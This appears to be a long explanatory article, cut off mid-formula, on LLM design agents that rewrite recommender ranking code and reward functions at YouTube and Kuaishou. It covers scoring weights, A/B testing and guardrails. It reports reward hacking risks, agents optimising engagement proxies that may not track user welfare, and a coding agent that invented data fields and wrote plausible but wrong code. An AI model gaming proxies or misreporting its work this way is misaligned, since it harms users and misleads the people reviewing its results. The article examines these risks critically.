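# AI Systems That Write Recommendation Algorithms, and Engagement as Their Objective

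## How a feed is ranked, and how AI systems came to write the ranking code

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on a service, such as the videos on a home page, the posts in a feed or the products in a shop. On a large service it shapes most of what people come across, because nobody can look through the whole catalogue. Engineers have traditionally improved these systems by hand. An engineer has an idea, writes the code, and tests it on past data and then on a share of live users. The company keeps the change if the metrics it tracks improve.

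Since early 2026, YouTube, Meta and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou have reported AI systems that do much of this work. These systems, called design agents, run on large language models. They propose changes to the recommender, write the code and test it, but they do not themselves choose which video a user sees next. Companies tend to judge the results by engagement metrics, which measure what users do, such as clicks, watch time and return visits. User welfare means how well off the service leaves its users, by their own considered judgement or by measures such as well-being. How much engagement and welfare differ, and whether optimising engagement faster helps or harms welfare, are still in dispute.

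### Retrieval, ranking and serving

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest example to work through because it has published the code behind its "For You" feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the current version's first release to January 20, 2026. Other services differ in the details, but Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that recommenders built for engagement follow a well-known template. He was writing about Twitter's earlier code release in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

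When a user opens the app, the software described by X loads that person's recent history (likes, replies, shares) and the list of accounts they follow, then gathers candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another, called Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts using two neural networks. One network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for each post. The posts whose embeddings best match the user's become candidates. This stage, called retrieval, has to use little compute because no service can run its best model over every post it holds. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked or muted account.

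X next ranks the remaining posts with a compute-intensive transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which it adapted from the Grok-1 model of its sister company xAI. For each post, the model estimates how likely the user is to do each of fifteen things, among them liking the post, replying, lingering over it, following the author, muting the author and reporting it. The model has access to the user's history and only one post at a time, so a post's score does not depend on the other candidates and X can store it for reuse. The software combines the estimates into a score, sorts the posts, takes the top ones, checks again for deleted posts, spam and gore, and serves what is left.

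*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read a later version of the code with AI help, says the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. According to Social Media Today, the average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed. A small change in ranking near the top can therefore determine whether someone sees a post at all.

### The scoring rule

The step that combines the estimates is one line of arithmetic:

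score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

The model supplies the probabilities and the company sets the weights. In the January code, X gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the weights. Take two posts and only two actions, likes and replies.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with weights 1 and 1 |
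|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

B scores much higher than A if a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but A scores higher if the two count the same. The order flips when a reply is worth one and a half likes. The posts and the user are the same in both columns, and the model's forecasts are equally good. Choosing the weights means deciding what the service should encourage, and data on how often people like and reply can't settle that value judgement.

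X withheld the actual weights from its January 2026 release. In *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, heise online complained that readers could see that a block counts against a post but not how heavily. A larger release in August included the weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but X still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Social Media Today, citing a Business Insider reporter's work, lists a like at 0.5, a repost at about 1, a follow at about 4, a reply at about 5 and a copied link at about 20. It lists a block at −31, a mute at −59 and a report at −234.

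The example's ten-to-one ratio of replies to likes is also X's ratio. With X's numbers, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.27. If B occasionally makes someone angry enough to report it and A never does, B falls behind A once the chance of a report passes roughly 0.07%, or about one in 1,400.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, so it is wrong to say that one report "cancels" 468 likes. The weights also correct for how common an action is. People report posts far less often than they like them, so without a large weight a report would hardly affect the ranking. Each weight therefore reflects both this correction and somebody's decision about how much the action should matter, so the weights are not neutral.

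Choosing which actions to count is also a judgement. The 2023 version of the formula apparently ignored whether a user would pause over a post. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan approved of this because people stare at trashy content they would never repost, so a system that rewards staring will supply more of it. X's January 2026 list includes dwell, the time a user lingers on a post. According to the reading of the August code in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, each predicted second of dwell adds 0.004 to the score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

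Companies adjust these settings frequently, which is why Twitter stored its weights apart from the rest of the code. In 2023, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, cited one reading of the weights in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights after an update as 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, which would mean one update halved the relative value of a reply. In the August 2026 figures, the ratio is about five to one, but the comparison is rough because the underlying model had changed by then.

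In the August code, X raised the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. This small edit is typical of ranking engineers' daily work, and it favours posts from friends whom the user is likely to answer. A design agent could propose such an edit as easily as a person could.

### The loss, the reward and the north star

"What the algorithm optimises" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument over recommender systems is confused because people switch between these meanings.

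The training loss measures how far a model's predictions are from what users did. If the model gives each of a thousand posts a 10% chance of a like and users like about a hundred of them, those predictions are right on average. A lower loss means better predictions, but the loss doesn't measure whether likes are worth having.

The reward function is the formula that defines which user responses count as success for a ranking model, and how much each one counts. X's weights are a simple version, which the software applies after the model makes its predictions. Other services build the reward into training, so the model learns to predict the reward directly.

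The north star metric is the top-level measure the company uses to decide whether to keep a change. X has not said what its north star metric is, but Social Media Today reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, cited rising time spent by new users as evidence that the new feed was working.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, the paper on YouTube's design agents, write the relation down as one optimisation problem inside another:

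inner problem: θ\*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

outer problem: Φ\* = the Φ that maximises M(θ\*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

θ stands for the millions of internal numbers in the ranking model, D for the logs of past user behaviour and L for the training loss. Φ is everything the engineers choose: the procedure that adjusts θ during training, the structure of the network, and the reward function. M is the north star metric, and G covers constraints such as the cost of training. Standard training software has long solved the inner problem of fitting θ. People worked on the outer problem of choosing Φ by trying a new one, retraining the model and checking the effect on M, and design agents take over that search.

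The reward function is part of Φ, so an agent working on the outer problem may be free to rewrite it. M is outside Φ and the formula takes it as given, so whoever picks M decides what the search optimizes. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model can lower its loss on a badly defined reward while its users become less satisfied, so they want to measure M on real users rather than infer it from the loss.

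### Tests on live users

Past data is of limited use for judging a new ranking, because logs record how people responded to the old one, and the new one shows them things the old one did not. An offline score, computed from logs before any user sees the change, takes little time and few resources to produce, but it may be wrong about whether the new ranking is better.

Companies therefore run A/B tests. The service randomly assigns users to two groups, shows one the current version and the other the changed version, and compares the groups on the north star metric. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance and by the change itself. If the changed version does better by more than chance would explain, the company can launch it to all users.

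The effects are usually tiny. *MLE Agents* (2026), a report on design agents in another large recommender system, presents a gain of 0.23% in search volume as an important result. Detecting such small effects requires very large tests. The usual rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × p(1 − p) / d² people for a test to detect an effect four times out of five, where p is the base rate and d is the difference. If half of all users return on a given day and a change lifts that to 50.1%, each group needs about four million people. Wang and colleagues add that the feedback takes days or weeks to arrive. Live traffic is therefore scarce even at YouTube, and a company has to use offline scores to decide which ideas to test.

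A company that judged changes only by a north star metric such as watch time would approve a change that raised watch time but doubled the number of complaints. Companies therefore also set guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a fixed limit. The instructions for YouTube's agent allow one such metric, whose real name has been removed, to rise by at most 1%.

Guardrails have two obvious weaknesses. They cover only what someone thought to measure, and only while the test runs, so a harm that takes a year to appear will pass. They also limit the effect of each change but not the total. Ten successive launches that each raise reports by 0.9% all clear a 1% guardrail, but together they raise reports by more than 9%, which can go unnoticed unless someone also compares the latest version with a much older one. An agent that multiplies the number of launches makes this second problem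 worse.

### Engagement, satisfaction and welfare

Engagement is how people behave on a service. Satisfaction is their judgment, usually of one item or one session, and a company can ask about it in a survey. Welfare is whether people are better off for having the service in their lives, which is a broader question and takes longer to answer.

A woman who watches short videos until two in the morning scores very high on engagement. If a survey appears at one o'clock, she may well give the last video five stars. If a friend asks her a week later whether she wants her evenings to go like that, she may say no. The service can easily record every user's engagement and can collect star ratings from a few, but it has no record of what she told her friend.

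The companies' own writing shifts between engagement and satisfaction. Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that the agents write reward functions that target "long-term user engagement", but later give the goal as long-term user satisfaction. They describe the true objective as a hidden variable that can be inferred only from delayed, noisy and sparse interactions. But if satisfaction can be inferred only from what people do, a measure of it is in practice another measure of behaviour, taken over a longer period. The longer period helps somewhat, since people who regret the time they spend on a feed may eventually leave, though people with a strong habit may not.

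Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a Stanford-led study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. The scoring rule can give a post the same credit for a furious reply as for a delighted one.

### From a fixed menu to new code

Software had taken over parts of the engineer's job before design agents arrived. According to heise online, Twitter's 2023 ranking system used hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, such as whether a post contained an image or how many followers its author had. By January 2026, X had dropped all of them and relied on its transformer to learn what matters from users' histories. People at X still chose the network's structure, the training procedure and the weights.

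Engineers began using automated machine learning, or AutoML, to make some of those choices. An engineer lists the settings to try, and a search procedure looks for the best combination. A common procedure, Bayesian optimisation, estimates statistically how well each untried combination will perform and uses those estimates to pick the next one to test. A related method, neural architecture search, assembles a network from a list of approved parts. Both can be very effective, but they can only find combinations of the options on the list. If an engineer offers ten learning rates, five batch sizes and four types of layer, the search will return one of 200 possible combinations.

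Wang and colleagues argue that AutoML is too narrow for the choices that matter most in a recommender. An AutoML system cannot read the results of past experiments, guess that the feed serves some group of users badly, and write the logic to fix it. A language model can at least attempt all of this, because it writes code and is not limited to a fixed set of programs.

The contrast comes from people presenting the newer method, and "new code" somewhat overstates the novelty. *MLE Agents* describes several successful changes as architectural ideas that the team had never tried, but it also says that the agent drew them from the wider industry and literature, so they were new only to that codebase. This may not matter much to a company, since a good idea from someone else's paper raises the metric just as well.

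### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A language model that writes code also writes a lot of bad code. Two systems from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that such a model can still be useful if a machine can check the results.

FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in December 2023, worked on mathematical problems. One was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate takes one of three values. The language model wrote short programs for building such sets, and an evaluator ran each program and counted the points in any valid set. High-scoring programs went back into the prompt as examples for the next attempt. After many rounds, FunSearch found a cap set in eight dimensions larger than any previously known.

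AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, extended the method from short functions to longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares it to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations and the evaluator as the measure of fitness. Pieced together from that paper, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the loop runs like this:

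1. A person supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a starting program (often a naive one) and an evaluator, which is code that returns a score for any candidate.
2. The system draws some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. The language model proposes a modified program.
4. The system compiles and runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
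5. Correct programs that rank near the top enter the database, the system discards the rest, and the loop returns to step 2.

Without a way to keep its programs varied, a loop like this tends to fill up with near-copies of the current best one and get stuck. AlphaEvolve can maintain variety by running several separate populations, or "islands". It can also use a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by traits such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so that a mediocre but unusual program remains available as a starting point for better ones.

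In step 5, the system ranks the programs by score to decide which to keep. It must do this without a person because it produces far more candidates than anyone could read. The problem description in the prompt gives the language model some direction when it writes programs. But selection depends on the score, so the system drops a low-scoring program even if it fits the intent of the description, and uses a high-scoring program as a parent of the next generation even if it doesn't.

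This does no harm with cap sets, because mathematicians want more points and the evaluator counts points. In most problems, even in mathematics, the score matches the goal less closely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting what they rewarded before it gave them valid solutions, even though they could recognise an invalid solution.

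A feed has no such check. Wang and colleagues say that recommender systems lack a clear oracle for user satisfaction, meaning that no procedure can take a ranking and correctly determine how well it satisfies users. A company that still wants to run the loop needs two substitutes in practice: an offline score that the agent can compute quickly and often, and an online metric from A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. The team in *MLE Agents* used offline scores mainly to give the agent fast feedback, and kept humans in charge of designing the objective, reviewing final models and running the online experiments. At YouTube, the agents may also rewrite the reward function to improve north star metrics, which their instructions list in order of importance.

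## YouTube: agents that rewrite the ranking model and its reward

Wang and four colleagues at Google built their design agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's language models, and deployed them on YouTube's watch page, where the recommender ranks further videos for someone already watching one. The agents can change three parts of Φ in the two-level problem described above: the optimiser (the training procedure), the architecture (the structure of the network), and the reward, which at YouTube is what the ranking model learns to predict.

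Of the changes the agents can make, edits to the reward matter most for what YouTube ends up recommending, because they change the target the model learns. A better optimiser or architecture helps the model learn the target it already has.

### The model the agents edit

The watch page uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to pick the actions that bring the most reward over time. For a viewer in state s and a ranking a, the model estimates Q(s, a), the total reward expected from then on. Wang and colleagues follow an approach from *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Four of the five people on Wang's team co-wrote that paper.

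Before that work, YouTube combined its predictions of clicks, watch time and other behaviour in a hand-built formula, much as X does, and tuned the formula by Bayesian optimisation. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network of roughly ten thousand parameters, which takes other models' predictions as its inputs. They assume that a viewer goes down the list and at each video either clicks, moves on or leaves the page. If there is only one objective, they prove, the best order ranks videos by

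score = p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

lift = (expected future reward after a click) − (expected future reward after leaving the page)

Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the viewer leave, and a lift of 4. Another has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of making the viewer leave, and a lift of 3. The scores are 2.0 and 2.5, so the second video ranks higher even though it is half as likely to be clicked.

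The lift includes a subtracted term because someone who leaves the watch page may open the home page and watch something from there. When Wu and colleagues set this term to zero, the watch page's contribution to the main metric rose by 0.2%, but the metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%. A change can therefore improve the metric on one page while lowering it across the site, which is a reason to read Wang and colleagues' site-wide results before their page-level ones.

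### From a proposal to a live test

An offline agent proposes changes and tests them on logged data, which takes hours. An online agent then runs much slower A/B tests on the few changes that do well.

The offline agent uses a prompt that describes the language model as a brilliant machine learning scientist. The prompt lists the online metrics to raise, in order of importance, along with the guardrails, the ranking model's current configuration and the results of past experiments. Engineers can add instructions, for instance to steer the agent towards one research area. Each proposal must contain a short explanation and a diff, which includes only the lines of code that change. When the team asked for the whole configuration file instead, the language model often dropped settings it should have kept or made syntax errors.

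By default, the language model also tended to propose small changes, such as a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. The team therefore asked for a fixed number of proposals in each of three categories, "exploration, exploitation, and innovation".

The past results come from the team's "experiment journal", a record of every earlier change with its offline and online outcomes. Because diffs are short, about a hundred entries fit into a prompt. Each day's run also starts with the previous day's best findings. Without such a history, the agent tended to propose generic textbook improvements.

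The online agent ranks all the candidates in the journal and keeps a top group of fixed size. It trains the candidates new to the group, checks that the training worked, and gives each one a share of live traffic. Candidates already on trial keep collecting data while they remain in the top group, and the agent shuts down any that drop out. It then writes the online metrics into the journal, where they influence the next round of proposals.

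Wang and colleagues present the guardrails in the prompt as protection against reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. These guardrails are weak because they can only influence which changes the language model proposes, and the model cannot determine whether a change will raise a metric by more than 1% until real users have seen it. Effective protection has to come from the live tests, the automated checks before a model goes live, and the people who read the results.

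### The optimiser and the architecture

A single agent with the whole codebase in its prompt got lost in irrelevant detail and began to make things up. The team therefore split the offline agent into three "personas", each with its own specialism, tools and test of success.

The optimiser and architecture personas can test their changes simply by comparing training losses, because the changes leave the reward alone and every candidate model is trained to predict the same numbers. Each persona writes several diffs, trains a model for each, ranks the diffs by loss and passes on only those with a statistically significant improvement.

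The optimiser persona replaced the training procedure, Adagrad, with RMSprop and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.005. Engineers had left these settings alone because tuning them took too many resources. The persona then made training eight times as fast, in two steps, by adjusting settings such as the number of examples the model processes at once.

The architecture persona went through hundreds of ideas before it found one of the team's most robust gains, a "gated path":

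output = value × gate

The network calculates both quantities from the same inputs, and the gate always lies between 0 and 1. This lets the network weaken a signal for some viewers and videos and leave it at full strength for others. In a later round, the persona changed the function that computes the gate and added a step that keeps the numbers in a stable range.

These discoveries, which Wang and colleagues call novel, are novel only in the same limited way as the changes in *MLE Agents*. The agents mostly tried known ideas that nobody on the team had found time for. RMSprop is a standard option in Keras, a common software library, and the engineers had asked for the "best Keras optimizer". The gated path resembles a published design called the Gated Linear Unit, as the team acknowledges. For another YouTube surface, the agents chose a "Wide & Deep" model, a design that Google researchers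 published in 2016.

### Rewriting the reward

The reward persona edits the code that calculates the reward for each logged interaction. The ranking model then trains on the resulting numbers as if they were the truth.

This persona can't use the loss to compare its candidates, because the loss measures the distance between the model's predictions and the reward, and the reward differs between candidates. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a reward that counts only clicks. It will have a lower loss than one trained on clicks plus satisfaction, because clicks alone are easier to predict. A reward of 1 for every video would bring the loss to zero but leave the model no basis for ranking. The loss also depends on the reward's scale. Halving every reward cuts a squared-error loss by three quarters without changing the order of the videos.

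The persona has two other tools. It uses one to run batch queries over YouTube's user logs and look for signals that predict the behaviour the company wants. It uses the other to train a model on a candidate reward and calculate a separate proxy metric from evaluation data. This metric is defined the same way for every candidate reward, so the persona can use it to compare them.

The team's example of such a proxy is "long-watch correlation", which is the correlation between the model's score for each video in the evaluation data and whether the viewer watched for longer than a set duration. If the videos with high scores are mostly the ones people watched for a long time, the correlation is high and the reward that produced the model looks good.

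Wu and colleagues used a similar check in 2024. They calculated their correlations only on videos that the system had moved to the top of the list at random, because ordinary logs reflect the old ranker's choices and can easily make the check misleading.

The proxy strongly affects which rewards are kept. Suppose one candidate reward counts minutes watched and another also counts good survey ratings. If viewers give top marks to a ninety-second video on fixing a tap, the second reward will train a model that ranks the video higher. That model's scores will track long watches less closely, so the second reward will lose. Wang and colleagues name survey responses among the signals a reward can use. But if the persona judges rewards by their correlation with long watches, it will keep survey responses only to the extent that they help predict long watches. The team states the persona's objective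 as finding signals that are "highly predictive of user engagement", which fits this reading.

The persona's main success was a new factor in the reward. With the anonymous labels of the published formula shortened, the change looks like this:

before: reward = (A + B) × C

after: reward = N × (A + B) × C

N = max(m, 1 − max(0, x) / c)

Wang and colleagues say that the new factor, N, reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. In the formula, x is a quantity from the logs, c scales it, and m is the lowest value N can take. If c is positive, N is 1 when x is zero and falls linearly to m as x grows. Because N falls as x grows, x is presumably some measure of inactivity. Where the logs have no value for x, the code treats it as zero and gives full credit. In an invented example, if x is the minutes since the viewer last touched the screen, c is 60 and m is 0.2, a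 view that used to earn 10 points would earn 5 after half an hour without a touch, and never less than 2.

It is hard to tell from this whether the new reward is better for viewers. If the inference is right, the factor would cut the credit for videos that keep playing after the woman who watches until two in the morning has fallen asleep, which seems like an improvement. It would not cut the credit for videos she watches while awake and wishing she were in bed, since she is tapping and scrolling the whole time. And because N multiplies the entire reward, it would discount any survey ratings inside A or B. A long concert that someone plays while cooking, and loves, would earn less credit than clips that someone else flicks through restlessly.

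The persona also tuned four numerical settings in the existing reward. It had no offline proxy for this task, and viewers' reactions in live tests were its only guide to what the reward should be. Engineers had spent several months trying and failing to find settings that would improve both the site-wide metric and the page's own. The agent found such settings in two weeks. This is perhaps the paper's clearest case of an agent beating people at the same job.

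### Results on live users

Wang and colleagues report A/B results for seven changes on the watch page and two on another, unnamed surface. Values in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Surface | Change | Site-wide metric | Surface's own metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch page | Switch to RMSprop | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Watch page | Training 4 times as fast | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, +0.13] |
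| Watch page | Training 2 times as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05] | +0.09% [+0.04, +0.15] |
| Watch page | Gated path | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% [+0.08, +0.21] |
| Watch page | Refined gate | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Watch page | New factor in the reward | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% [+0.13, +0.22] |
| Watch page | Tuned reward settings | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% [+0.13, +0.29] |
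| Other surface | Switch to the FTRL optimiser | +0.03% [+0.01, +0.05] | +0.16% [+0.06, +0.26] |
| Other surface | Wide & Deep model | +0.08% [+0.04, +0.13] | +1.10% [+0.98, +1.22] |

The two reward changes produced the largest gains on the watch page's metric. Only four of the seven watch-page changes had a clear effect site-wide. If the effects of all seven add up, which they may not, the total is 0.20% site-wide and 0.91% for the watch page. If the site-wide metric were watch time, 0.20% would be about seven seconds per hour.

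The refined gate raised the watch page's metric by 0.12% but had no detectable effect on YouTube as a whole. This may be only because a gain on one page is diluted across the whole site, but the page could also have drawn viewing away from other parts of YouTube, as in the 2024 test without the subtraction.

Luck can explain some of these numbers, but not most of them. A team that tests many changes and reports the winners will tend to report lucky ones. With 95% intervals, about one useless change in forty will show a significant gain, and the agents test many changes. The online agent also drops candidates while data are still coming in, which favours those that had a good first week. Even so, an estimate like +0.17%, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.22, is much too far from zero for luck to explain. The intervals for the site-wide estimates come closer to zero, and the one for the tuned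 reward settings goes as low as 0.01%.

The team compared the agents' improvements with all launches on the surface over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements outperformed 64% of the human launches on the site-wide metric and 73% on the surface's own metric.

How impressive that is depends on how the team calculated the average. If it calculated the share of human launches that each agent change beat, then averaged those shares, an ordinary set of changes would score 50% and the agents did moderately better. If it instead averaged the agents' gains and compared that average with the human launches, the comparison overstates the agents' performance. For example, if eight of ten human launches gained 0.01% and two gained 0.20%, the average gain would be 0.048%, so the average human launch would "outperform" 80% of human launches. It is also unclear how many human launches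 there were and how many had another purpose, such as cutting costs.

The largest improvements made by people were bigger than the agents'. In 2024, Wu and colleagues gained 0.21% on their top-line metric from the first version of their ranking function and 0.66% from the term for viewers who leave the page. The two papers may use different metrics, so the comparison is inexact, but every site-wide gain from the agents is below 0.1%. On this evidence, the agents are good at finding many small improvements to a system whose basic design came from people.

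### Speed, cost and what the agent needs

The agents' advantage is the number of experiments they can run. Wang and colleagues estimate, to a rough order of magnitude, that engineers working by hand ran one to ten experiments a week and that the agents run about a hundred. Each experiment used to take roughly one to ten hours of an engineer's time and now takes none. Kuaishou also claims that its own agents run experiments at a much faster pace.

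The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, or about $110 a day, which is a small fraction of an engineer's pay. But this covers only tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Each candidate ranking model still takes as much computing power to train and run as before, so the computing cost of ten times as many experiments is about ten times as high. The paper doesn't give a total cost.

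The team also tested which parts of the system matter. It had several versions of the agent try to lower the loss by changing the optimiser and its settings. Each version made six independent runs of 70 ideas. The results below are on a standardised scale where lower is better.

| Version of the agent | Loss [interval] |
|---|---|
| Full system (Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole history sorted by loss) | −0.84 [−1.70, −0.01] |
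| Only the five best past results | −0.72 [−1.49, 0.05] |
| No "expert engineer" role in the prompt | −0.52 [−1.43, 0.38] |
| Whole history, sorted by date | 0.06 [−0.93, 1.05] |
| Only the single best past result | 0.11 [−0.76, 0.98] |
| Smaller model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.85 [0.66, 1.05] |
| No history | 1.05 [0.94, 1.16] |

The smaller model and the version without a history are clearly worse than the full system, so an agent like this depends on a strong language model and a record of past experiments. YouTube has far more such records than an outsider could collect. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the expert role is critical and that the full, sorted history is essential, but their data don't show this. The first five intervals overlap heavily, and six runs are too few to tell those versions apart.

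All of these comparisons concern the optimiser, not the reward. Optimisers can be compared clearly by their loss, and a stronger language model finds a better one. That doesn't mean it also writes a reward closer to what viewers want, and there is no equivalent of the loss to check this.

### What people still do

The abstract describes agents that "autonomously generate, train, and deploy" changes. In the body of the paper, Wang and colleagues say that engineers must still give the offline agent an initial research idea and, at the end, review the metrics that the online agent has collected. Engineers can also add instructions along the way. The prompt gives the agent its north star metrics, their order of importance and the guardrails, so people choose those as well.

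The final review is therefore the main point at which a person could object to a new reward. Wang and colleagues describe it as a review of experiment metrics, which alone would not reveal a problem like the one with the concert and the restless clips. To notice it, a reviewer would have to read the formula and think about whom it rewards. The paper doesn't say whether reviewers do this, or how often they reject a change that raised the metrics.

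The team writes that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success". This is true of the ranking model's success, which the reward defines, but not of YouTube's, because the agent cannot edit the north star metrics. That restriction is a real safeguard, since a reward that is easy to satisfy but pointless will fail in the A/B test, whatever its offline score. However, the A/B test can only be as good as the north star metrics, and the paper provides the least information about those.

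### "Long-term user satisfaction"

Wang and colleagues name long-term user satisfaction as their goal. YouTube also names it on its help pages, where it describes the algorithm's two goals as helping viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction".

YouTube had long since moved from clicks to watch time when Xu, Badam and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* that surveys add information that engagement data don't contain. Survey answers are sparse, so the researchers trained a second network to fill the gaps. Christakopoulou explains in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* that this network predicts how satisfied users were with everything they consumed, and that the reward uses these predictions. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their main objective was long-term cumulative user satisfaction,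 and referred readers to this work for the definition.

The north star metrics of 2026 thus quite possibly include survey answers, but Wang and colleagues don't name those metrics. The prompt uses the labels "Metric#1" and "Metric#2", and the results use "YouTube-level metric" and "surface-level metric". They mention survey responses, watch time and retention among roughly a hundred signals and combinations that a reward might use, but don't say which ones the winning reward uses. They call the north star metrics "business metrics" throughout.

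They point to a different line of research for the reward persona's proxies. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for behaviour that predicts whether people will visit a platform more often. They followed two million infrequent users of a very large service for 20 weeks, and about 2.3% became frequent users. They looked for habits that set this group apart, such as consuming a wider range of topics. Their measures included the share of items a person consumed nearly to the end or for a long time, and the share the person had consumed before. Adding the most predictive habits to a recommender's reward improved what they call long-term user experience in live experiments.

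They use that to mean return visits. They acknowledge that this is only one aspect of a good experience, and "imagine" that people will come back more often as their experience improves. But visit counts cannot show whether people return because their experience has improved or because their habit has grown stronger.

Their study also found that the infrequent users who became frequent ones took a median of 14 weeks to do so. Live tests are usually much shorter, and Wu and colleagues' tests in 2024 lasted about a week. A test of that length ends before most such changes appear. It can measure the short-term behaviour that accompanied these changes in the past, but the agents' new rewards might weaken the link between the two.

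The results for the nine changes include no separate measure of welfare, such as survey scores for each arm of a test or data on regret, sleep or self-control. The A/B results show that the agents can raise the metrics YouTube chose, but this is evidence that viewers are more satisfied only if those metrics measure satisfaction well, which an outsider can't check.

YouTube could run such a check without much difficulty. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends external surveys that ask people whether they regret their time on a platform, and treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that the design is failing users' long-term preferences. By the earlier rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a rise in regret from 30% to 31% of users would take about 34,000 answers in each group. A single launch that moves the main metric by 0.05% is unlikely to shift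 regret that much, so a fairer test would compare the current ranker with the one YouTube had before the agents started work.

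## Kuaishou: agents that raise time spent in the app

Kuaishou (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that its short-video app had an average of 412.3 million daily users. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes design agents that the company ran for three weeks on two parts of the app. The team reports gains in time spent for the main feed and gains in revenue for "life services" recommendations.

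Together, the main-feed changes increased time in the app by 0.561%, or about 20 seconds per hour. If that holds for everyone, it equals the time 2.3 million additional average users would spend. YouTube's agents mostly change the model behind the ranking. AgentX can do this too, but its three-week trial focused on ranking strategies, such as the formula that turns predictions into an order.

### From a request to a live test

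AgentX starts from a loose request. In the case that Lao and colleagues describe most fully, the request was to raise watch time in the main feed while holding steady the user-experience guardrails and "real-show", which is apparently the number of videos that reach users' screens.

A brainstorming agent first writes down the limits of the task, including the objective, the parts of the system it may change and the known guardrails. It then looks for evidence in reviews of past launches, documentation of Kuaishou's code, data on users and research papers. Each idea gets a score:

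score = weighted sum of (fit with the objective, business validity, feasibility, completeness, evidence) − weighted risk

The risk term covers repeats of old experiments and "unsafe trade-offs", among other defects. Benefit to users has no term of its own, so it affects the score only through the objective and the risk term.

For the watch-time request, the agent produced five ideas, including protecting users who are sensitive to negative feedback. It chose instead to boost videos with high "post-consumption value" (PCV), a measure of what people do after watching, such as sharing, saving or replaying the video. The reasoning was sensible, since these actions might indicate lasting value that clicks and watch time miss.

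A validation agent can pass at most two ideas per round, and a person then approves, revises, defers or rejects each one. A coding agent writes the change, and some of its errors are hard to spot. Before the team made it look up the real data fields, it could invent one, such as "author live cpm boost", and write code that looked reasonable but read the wrong data or none. The coding agent now has to check every field, keep new features off by default and get its code through a trial run.

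The agents' instructions leave several steps to people, although the abstract says that AgentX "autonomously" generates, implements and evaluates experiments. The launch agent may not create an A/B test itself and has to ask a person for one. It then finds a free share of traffic and enters the settings, but it widens the rollout only when a person authorises it. The evaluation agent corrects for pre-existing differences between the groups where it has the data, and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. It also records why ideas failed, so that the brainstorming agent can avoid them.

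### What happened to the post-consumption-value idea

The coding agent's first version was a simple multiplier:

score = R × (1 + β × P)

R is a relevance-oriented base score, P is the video's PCV and β is a fixed weight. In the live test, watch time rose slightly, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Active devices, use by people aged 18 to 30 and several measures of diversity fell slightly.

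The evaluation agent concluded that the idea was promising but noisy. PCV can be high for viral or bait-like videos, and the formula did nothing to protect watch time. The agents came back with a second version:

score = D × (1 + β(u) × max(P − τ, 0))

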